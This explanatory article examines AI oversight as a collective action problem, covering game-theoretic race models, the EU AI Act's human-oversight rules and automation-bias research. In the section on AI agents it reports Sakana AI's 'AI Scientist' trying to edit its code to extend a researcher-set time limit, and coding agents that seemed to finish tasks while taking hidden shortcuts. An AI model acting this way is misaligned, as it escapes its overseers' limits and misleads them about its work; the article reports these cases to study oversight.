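# Collective Action and Institutional Design for Society-Wide Oversight of AI

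## The basic ideas: oversight, public goods and free-riding

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means observing what AI systems and their developers do, judging it, and correcting or stopping it where necessary. Users, AI companies, outside researchers and government agencies all do some of this work, but people who write about AI policy disagree about who should do most of it. Some hold that each user and each company can be responsible for its own conduct. Others compare oversight to clean air or national defence, because everyone gains from it but nobody has much reason to provide it alone. They conclude that it needs shared institutions such as laws, inspectorates and treaties. Both sides borrow their terms from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

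### What an overseer must be able to do

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to flag signs of bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who spots a false alarm changes the report for that patient. A safety officer who reviews many results may notice that the tool does badly with some kinds of patient, and a hospital committee can then restrict its use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to describe oversight as a loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening, and watching what the intervention changes.

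The loop works only if the person in it meets four conditions, which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The overseer must be able to change the outcome (causal power), must know enough to recognise the danger and what would avert it (epistemic access), must be able to decide and follow through (self-control), and must want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). Someone who can only watch lacks causal power, and so does someone whose stop button does not work. Self-control can be difficult to maintain, since a person who monitors a fleet of self-driving cars through long uneventful shifts will struggle to keep paying attention.

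Both papers deal mainly with people who supervise a particular system in use, but the same conditions apply, with little change, to anyone who supervises a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. An inspector may be allowed to read test results but lack the power to delay a release. A regulator may have the power to ban a product but lack knowledge of the model because it never sees it before release. An auditor may have both the knowledge and the power but prefer not to use them because its income depends on the company it audits.

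People can do this work at several levels. A user or operator sees one conversation or task and can reject the result. A company sees patterns across its customers, as well as models it has not released, and can retrain or withdraw a model unless it has already published it for anyone to copy. The companies in an industry can agree on common tests and warn one another of dangers. A state can force companies to disclose information and can fine or close them, but its power mostly ends at its borders, so states must handle some tasks together. The public sees the least, though its members can vote, sue, complain and take their business elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, because this creates only an illusion of control. A user who clicks "approve" on work they cannot check is in roughly that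 position.

### Benefits that everyone shares

An externality is a harm or benefit from an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. A developer that skips a month of safety testing gains that time for itself, but if its model then helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. Externalities can also be beneficial. When a developer publishes a way to detect a dangerous flaw, its rivals can use the method without having paid for the research.

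A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists usually add a second condition, that one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. A stable climate meets both conditions. Fish in the open ocean fail the second, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest. A satellite network fails the first, because its owner can cut off people who have not paid. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the cost of its own precautions but captures only part of the benefit.

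Only some oversight is a public good. A hospital that tests a diagnostic tool before buying it does so mostly for its own patients, and a testing firm can sell its reports to subscribers only. The public goods include published test methods, shared warnings and, most importantly, a lower chance of a disaster that would harm both customers and bystanders.

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions under which members of a group are tempted to free-ride: what each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, each is likely to lose more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. Each member can then reason that their own contribution won't determine whether the good is provided.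 The contribution may be money or effort, as when companies pay into a fund for safety research, or restraint, as when a company holds back a model that is not ready.

Free-riding is one form of a collective action problem, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation is difficult because the parties' interests conflict. Two friends who agree to meet "at the cathedral" and go to different cathedrals have an easier problem, because they want the same thing and lack only information. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, argues that making each AI system reliable is not enough, because developers or nations pursuing their own interests can still bring about an outcome that none of them wants.

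Public trust is a shared good for AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, raises the prospect of an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, after which the public might turn against the whole industry. Self-interested firms then face "a classic free-rider problem", since each would like the others to pay to prevent such an accident. The paper also describes a hypothetical startup founder who sincerely believes he has made a superhuman AI safe, dismisses the few people who warn him, and releases it. Free-riding does not describe this founder well, because he sees no further safety work to leave to others. Rewards for taking care may therefore not influence him.

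### Olson's argument about large groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that self-interest does not necessarily lead people with a common interest to act together to further it, although social scientists had long assumed that they would. In his example of a competitive industry, every firm would like a higher price, and the firms together could raise it by producing less. But a small firm that cuts its own output hardly moves the price and sells less, so each firm keeps producing and the price falls. The firms also will not voluntarily pay for a lobby to win government price supports, even if they all want them. Olson concluded that unless a group is small, or something compels or separately rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests".

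Olson's best evidence is the state. It can draw on patriotism, often on a shared language or religion, and on everyone's need for law and order to do business. Yet no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, and states levy taxes instead. Olson argued that in a large organisation one missing payment makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody changes course because of it. This answers critics who might say that a sensible member would pay for fear that others would follow a bad example and the organisation would collapse.

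The separate rewards need not be large, but they must go only to those who contribute. Olson called these rewards "selective incentives" in a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008). A government contract open only to AI companies that accept outside inspection would be a selective incentive, but safety for everyone would not be, because companies that refused inspection would benefit from it too.

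In small groups, by contrast, some members may contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for the group. The largest members tend to contribute more than their share, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. David Hume had recognised the importance of group size in the eighteenth century. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project fails if he drops out, but that in a group of a thousand each will look for a pretext to leave the work to others.

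Olson's argument, applied to AI, suggests that the companies will organise and the public will not. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so they might manage some voluntary restraint, though probably too little. A disaster would harm billions of people, but hardly any of them has enough at stake individually to spend months studying a company's safety tests. Olson also observed that a good for one group can harm another, as when a tariff helps an industry but raises prices for its customers. An agreement to slow down AI might likewise make the world safer or merely protect the firms that signed it. His prediction does not always hold, since the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that looked after shared resources under rules they made themselves.

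### Two developers, careful or hasty

A small example shows how much depends on the exact incentives. Two developers, A and B, are each about to release a new model. Each must choose to be careful (finish the safety tests and release late) or hasty (release now) without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer overall, including its own share of any harm.

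| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A does better by being hasty (4 instead of 3). If B is hasty, A still does better by being hasty (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both choose haste and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested robbers who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by being hasty.

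The reward for being the only hasty developer could fall from 4 to 2 if customers learned to avoid untested models, or if the developer expected to suffer badly from any accident it caused.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A now prefers care (3 instead of 2). If B is hasty, A still prefers haste (1 instead of 0). Two outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone: both careful, or both hasty. This is a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a deer only together, while any of them can slip away and catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, describes the players as torn between mutual benefit and personal risk. In the table above, A should be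 careful if it thinks B more than 50% likely to be careful. (With probability *p* that B is careful, care brings A 3*p* on average and haste brings 1 + *p*, and the first is larger once *p* exceeds one half.)

The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, which usually means enforcement. A developer gains an extra 1 from haste whatever its rival does, so the expected penalty for haste must exceed 1. If inspectors catch every hasty release, any fine above 1 is enough. If they catch half, the fine must exceed 2, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10. In the stag hunt, no fine is necessary. The developers mainly need good reason to believe that the other is being careful, and an inspector with no power to punish could provide this assurance by reporting honestly what each is doing.

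Assurance gets harder as the group grows. Suppose five developers face the stag hunt's payoffs, and one hasty developer can spoil the result for the rest. Each then needs to believe that the probability of all four others being careful is above one half. If their choices are independent, each of the four must be more than about 84% likely to be careful. Skyrms reads Hume's meadow this way. He is also pessimistic about a group escaping once everyone has settled on the safe, poor option, because whoever changes first loses, though he notes experiments in which people do take the risk.

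Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which is easier to solve. Developers release models repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's haste with haste. Skyrms compares a player who always defects with one who cooperates until the other defects and never afterwards. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above and a 60% chance of another round after each one, two conditionally careful developers get 7.5 each on average. An always hasty developer facing a conditionally careful one gets only 5.5 and leaves its rival with 1.5, while two always hasty developers get 2.5 each. This is a stag hunt because each strategy is the best response to itself. The result holds only if developers can detect one another's haste and if there is a next round, which a large enough catastrophe would prevent.

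People who build formal models of AI races disagree about which payoff table fits AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the answer depends largely on how harmful those states believe a loss of control would be.

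### AI in December 2026

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, which now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little human guidance. Some of their leaders say that development is moving too fast for safety work to keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", by which he meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to support international work on the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Those companies remain rivals,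 and each may still reason that if it slows down, another will press ahead.

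## The case for placing responsibility on individual people and companies

People who want to leave AI oversight to individual people or companies disagree about which of them should be responsible. Some put the duty on the person who uses or supervises an AI system, because that person knows the situation and can act at once. Others put it on each AI company, because the company built the system and can slow down without waiting for anyone. The case for companies rests on evidence about their incentives, while the case for users rests on evidence about what people can notice and do when a machine makes a mistake, which psychologists have studied for decades.

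### Companies that police themselves

With his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked the US government for, among other things, an exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies could discuss slowing down together. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on terms that restrict competition. David Sacks, who was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and then became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, objected the same night. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two companies that they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He saw no need for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process because, in his view, product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. Sacks also wrote that if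 the companies did not pace themselves voluntarily, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to steer the rules meant to restrain it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Two days later, Sacks told Bloomberg that making a safe product is a basic duty, which companies should not trade for legal exemptions. But he also said he would accept limited standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors had no ties to AI companies, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). His advice to "agree" is also less individual than it sounds, because it assumes that two companies can settle the matter between themselves. In the same interview, he called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. That description is doubtful, since Google, Meta and SpaceX also train their own large models.

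Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, and that each can do so alone. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his example, that Meta held back its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added.

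President Trump took a similar position. On 29 September he said that AI executives "understand that they have to self-police" and promised that the government would not limit AI development. He also argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). The same day, he and the heads of several companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which he called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

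A developer knows more about its models than any regulator does. It can halt a training run in an afternoon without first persuading its rivals, Congress or the Chinese government, while a law may take years and a treaty longer. Companies do sometimes use this power. For example, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting. Placing responsibility on a particular person or company also makes it clear whom to blame if something goes wrong.

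Zuckerberg is in effect denying that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, lawsuits and lost customers already cost a hasty developer more than it gains by rushing. That may be true when a product hurts identifiable customers who can sue. It is less clear when nobody can trace the harm to one model, or when the harm is so large that the company could not pay for it. The delays at Meta and OpenAI are evidence that a company will sometimes give up time on a particular product, but neither delay required the company to let a rival pull ahead for good, which would be a harder sacrifice to make.

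### The person at the controls

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the most useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and that no central authority can collect it. He was writing about prices and planning, but his argument also applies to AI. A radiologist may know that a shadow on a scan comes from last month's surgery. A loan officer may know that an applicant's income fell because she was on maternity leave. The company that trained the AI model they use knows neither fact, and a regulator hears of the case months later, if at all.

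An individual can also act faster than a committee. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. No committee could have made that decision in the time available. But Petrov's case is famous because it ended well, so it is weak evidence of how often people in his position decide correctly.

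Naming one overseer may also keep people from assuming that someone else is checking. For these reasons, lawmakers often require a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an automated system's actions or who can override them.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known rule of this kind. Article 14 covers "high-risk" uses of AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. As far as is appropriate to the case, the overseers must be able to:

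- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, border control and asylum.

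Compared with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, the list is strong on causal power and epistemic access. It is weak on self-control, because it covers only people's awareness of a bias, and it omits the fourth condition, whether they want to reduce the risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about individual overseers, but the duties fall on organisations. The developer must build or specify the controls. Under Article 26, the hospital, bank or employer that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These duties imply that an individual overseer needs help from others.

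None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amending law delayed the first date by 16 months but did not change the human-oversight duties. The delay came partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for technical standards on how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for showing that their human overseers are effective.

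### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can get around by having an employee click through the machine's recommendations. Others require that an official keep the discretion to override the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" human input, for example from someone who understands how the algorithm works. All three approaches depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green argued from experimental research that people mostly cannot.

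Green saw a second flaw that follows from the first: ineffective human oversight that everyone trusts makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and that judges received written warnings about its limits. This safeguard depends on the judges' ability to discount a bad score. Green did not measure what happened under each of the 41 policies, so his conclusion depends on how well the experimental results apply in real offices.

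In one of the clearest of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. With every image, the radiologists saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

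| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were free to reject any suggestion, yet even the very experienced group gave the right grade less than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong. There is reason for some caution about these results, because no patient's health was at stake, only five readers were very experienced, and the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion.

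An older experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999), made that last comparison. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students who had it missed problems that the others caught, which psychologists call an omission error. They also followed its wrong advice when the gauges, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it, which is called a commission error. The students were not pilots, but they made mistakes similar to those of the radiologists, who were experts.

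### Blame without control

If an overseer misses an error for these reasons, it may seem unfair to hold that person responsible. Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an accident but absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and its makers. In one of Elish's cases, the Three Mile Island accident, many accounts blamed the operators, who had failed to realise that a valve was stuck open. But the light on their panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close, not whether the valve had closed.

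Responsibility was less clear-cut in a more recent accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that predictably sets in when people monitor a car that usually drives well. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

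AI agents make the overseer's task harder still. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh point out that a user of ordinary software delegates an action, while a user of an agent also delegates discretion over how to reach the goal. The agent turns the goal into a plan and carries it out with whatever tools it has, and it can go wrong at either step. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments ran past the time limit the researchers had set. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. A user who looked only at the finished result might never have known about the attempted change.

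Users can supervise an agent by setting its permissions and constraints beforehand, watching it work, or examining its records afterwards. Setting constraints requires them to foresee what the agent might do. Watching every step takes up most of the time the agent was meant to save. Examining the records comes too late if the agent has already deleted the files. OpenAI nevertheless told users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control", because the system asks permission before important actions and users can interrupt it. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent, much as the students with the flight aid did.

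Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers give coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and then check the results and logs. Some agents appeared to finish a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data, which the team found only on closer review. This kind of fieldwork shows how errors escape notice but not how often, and scientists looking for an agent's mistakes will catch more of them than an office worker with a deadline.

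### Training, authority and better tools

A defender of individual oversight can accept all of this and reply that the overseers in these cases were badly prepared. A crash by an untrained pilot doesn't show that planes should have no pilots. On this view, overseers need proper training, real authority and tools that help them see what the machine is doing.

Authority does the least by itself. The radiologists had complete authority, and they still followed the wrong suggestions.

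Training helps with some errors. In a later flight experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt explicitly taught some participants about automation bias. These participants were less likely to follow bad advice, but just as likely to miss a problem that the computer had not flagged. This matters for Article 14, which relies on awareness of the bias. Crews of two also did no better than people working alone, which is a poor sign for rules that simply add a second person. The EU's rule for identification systems may work better than having two people watch one screen, because it requires two *separate* confirmations. The mammography results suggest that experience helps too, but a hospital cannot staff every shift with its most experienced radiologists.

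In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is some of the best evidence for the individual view, since it suggests that personal responsibility makes people more careful. But these people had accurate gauges to check, and responsibility cannot help someone who has no independent way to find out what the machine got wrong.

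Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that force users to think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by having them give their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company competing for satisfied users has a reason to leave those designs out. Passi and Singh see the same conflict in AI agents, which companies sell as seamless although good oversight needs deliberate friction.

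The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), who combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The case for having a person check each output is therefore likely to weaken as AI improves, at least if the aim is average accuracy. A person who is there to prevent a rare disaster might still be worth having even if they slightly lower the average, but these experiments were not designed to test that.

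Individual oversight can work when people are better than the machine at the task, can check its output against something independent, and have the time and incentive to do so. A radiologist with a good scan and enough time may meet these conditions, but a person who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day probably does not.

The overseer can rarely create these conditions. The employer decides how many cases a radiologist must read in an hour, and the developer decides what an agent records. Gaube and colleagues therefore define human oversight as a deliberate activity, often distributed across an organisation, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In their framework, people who correct single outputs (real-time oversight) need support from people who look for patterns (systemic oversight) and people who enforce the rules (compliance oversight). For example,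 a manager who reads one application at a time may find nothing wrong with any of the rejections made by an unfair hiring tool. The bias appears only when someone compares the rejection rates of different groups.

Green would go further by requiring a government agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify using one at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public would then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would be slow, and the reviewers might defer to the agency's experts just as users defer to machines. But it would put the burden of proof on the organisation that chooses the system. If the same rule applied to a hospital buying an AI tool for mammograms, the hospital would have to run an experiment like Dratsch's on its own radiologists before it could count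 them as a safeguard.

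## The case for treating oversight as a collective problem

A frontier developer that tests its models carefully protects people only from those models, and it may fall behind a rival that spends the same months building a stronger one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes this as a collective action problem. Many of the companies' own staff signed an open letter on pacing that acknowledges that no single lab can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

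The case for treating oversight as a collective problem rests on the claims that competition makes developers less careful than they would like to be, and that a developer that stays careful anyway cannot make up for one that does not.

### A model of the race

The best-known argument for the first claim is a short piece of mathematics. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five parts:

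1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore runs a 30% risk.
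5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much skill matters. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. If µ is 10, dropping precautions gains a team very little.

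In one example, two teams race with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with full precautions, and one considers lowering its safety level by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Since a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth nothing, that adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it would now run a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains about 0.005 overall by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

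As both teams keep cutting precautions, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.5, a further cut would gain a team only 0.005 and lose it the same amount, so both teams stop. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have with full precautions, so neither has gained anything.

For *n* teams in this situation, the safety level settles at µ / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. In the example, halving the enmity or doubling µ brings both teams back to full precautions. Five teams would settle at 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. More teams make the race more dangerous because a small cut in safety still adds as much to a team's chance of winning, but the added risk only hurts the team when it would have won anyway. With five teams, that happens one time in five, so the first cut lowers a team's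 expected payoff by 0.002, instead of 0.005 with two teams.

Information can also add to the danger. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

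A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions if the race is close. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it took full precautions, a safety level of 1, the other team could and would overtake it by dropping to just below 0.7. The leader is secure only if it cuts its own level to 0.3, because the other team could then overtake it only by taking no precautions, which guarantees a disaster. The leader then wins, with a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that cannot tell whether the race is close have to consider the average case, in which a small cut in safety rarely decides the result.

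There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is then less likely to win. If enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that teams choose once, cannot respond to one another, and can cause a disaster only if they win. But the model does show that the result can be bad even if nobody is reckless. Each team in the example would prefer a race with full precautions but gives them up for good reasons.

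### What one careful company can achieve

Recent models let developers respond to one another, and some results are more hopeful. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. If that danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and self-interest alone leads them to pause and let safety catch up. At levels in between, they may settle into either pattern.

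Hidden information makes restraint harder in this model, whereas in the 2013 model it made the race safer. A firm that can conceal its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from abandoning restraint. The later result is probably the better guide for frontier developers, which release models repeatedly and see one another's releases. It supports the case for outside monitoring, as the stag hunt does.

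Unlike the two firms in this model, real developers do not know exactly where the line between safe and dangerous lies, and they disagree about it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When the players were unsure where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

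Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. He borrows a scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In that scenario, a lab acting alone would accept a month's delay only if the delay removed 33 times as much danger as would justify it under a rule binding all three. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and it also fears losing the commercial prize for leadership.

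If a common rule slowed all three labs to the pace that was best for them jointly, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If one lab slowed to that pace alone, its rivals would slow down somewhat too, and the chance would fall to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction under the common rule, close to a proportional one-third share. But under Gan's formula for the prize, the lab that slowed alone would see its chance of winning fall from one in three to little more than 1%.

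These figures depend on the starting assumptions. Gan chose the importance of the prize to make the labs race at the speed set in the scenario, so the model cannot prove that they will race. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, a month's delay must achieve about 7 times as much to be worthwhile for a racing lab as it must under the common rule.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects that succeeding would do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win. This could be one reason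 some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology that might cause it.

One way to reduce the danger would be to have fewer competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that consolidation can help in some conditions. But a merged company would face less pressure from customers and hold more power over everyone else. Common rules are attractive partly because they could reduce the danger while leaving several companies in business.

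### Five conditions that favour cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked what would make companies in such a race more willing to be careful. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identified five factors, corresponding to the parts of the two-developer game: how likely the other developer is to be careful, and how good each of the four outcomes is.

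| Factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the others to be careful | Outside inspectors confirm that every developer ran its safety tests |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all are careful | Hospitals buy more AI from every supplier once the whole industry has a good record |
| Low exposure | A developer loses little if it alone is careful | Customers have long contracts and wait for a delayed model |
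| Low advantage | A developer gains little if it alone is hasty | Large buyers refuse any model that has not passed independent tests |
| Shared downside | Everyone suffers if all are hasty | A serious accident would lead governments to shut down all the developers |

Small changes in payoffs can make developers more willing to be careful. In the stag hunt described earlier, where a lone careful developer gets 0, each developer should be careful only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful. If a government contract raised that 0 to 0.5, the threshold would fall to one in three. A company that shows trust or suspicion toward a rival also gives the rival a reason to return it.

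Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work. The companies can still compete over everything else, and the public should usually want them to. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers. The case for helping developers cooperate therefore covers only competition that harms other people.

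### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

The second claim, that careful developers cannot make up for a careless one, is true of some kinds of oversight and false of others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noticed that economists usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. He showed that the amount provided may instead depend on the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot or best-effort good).

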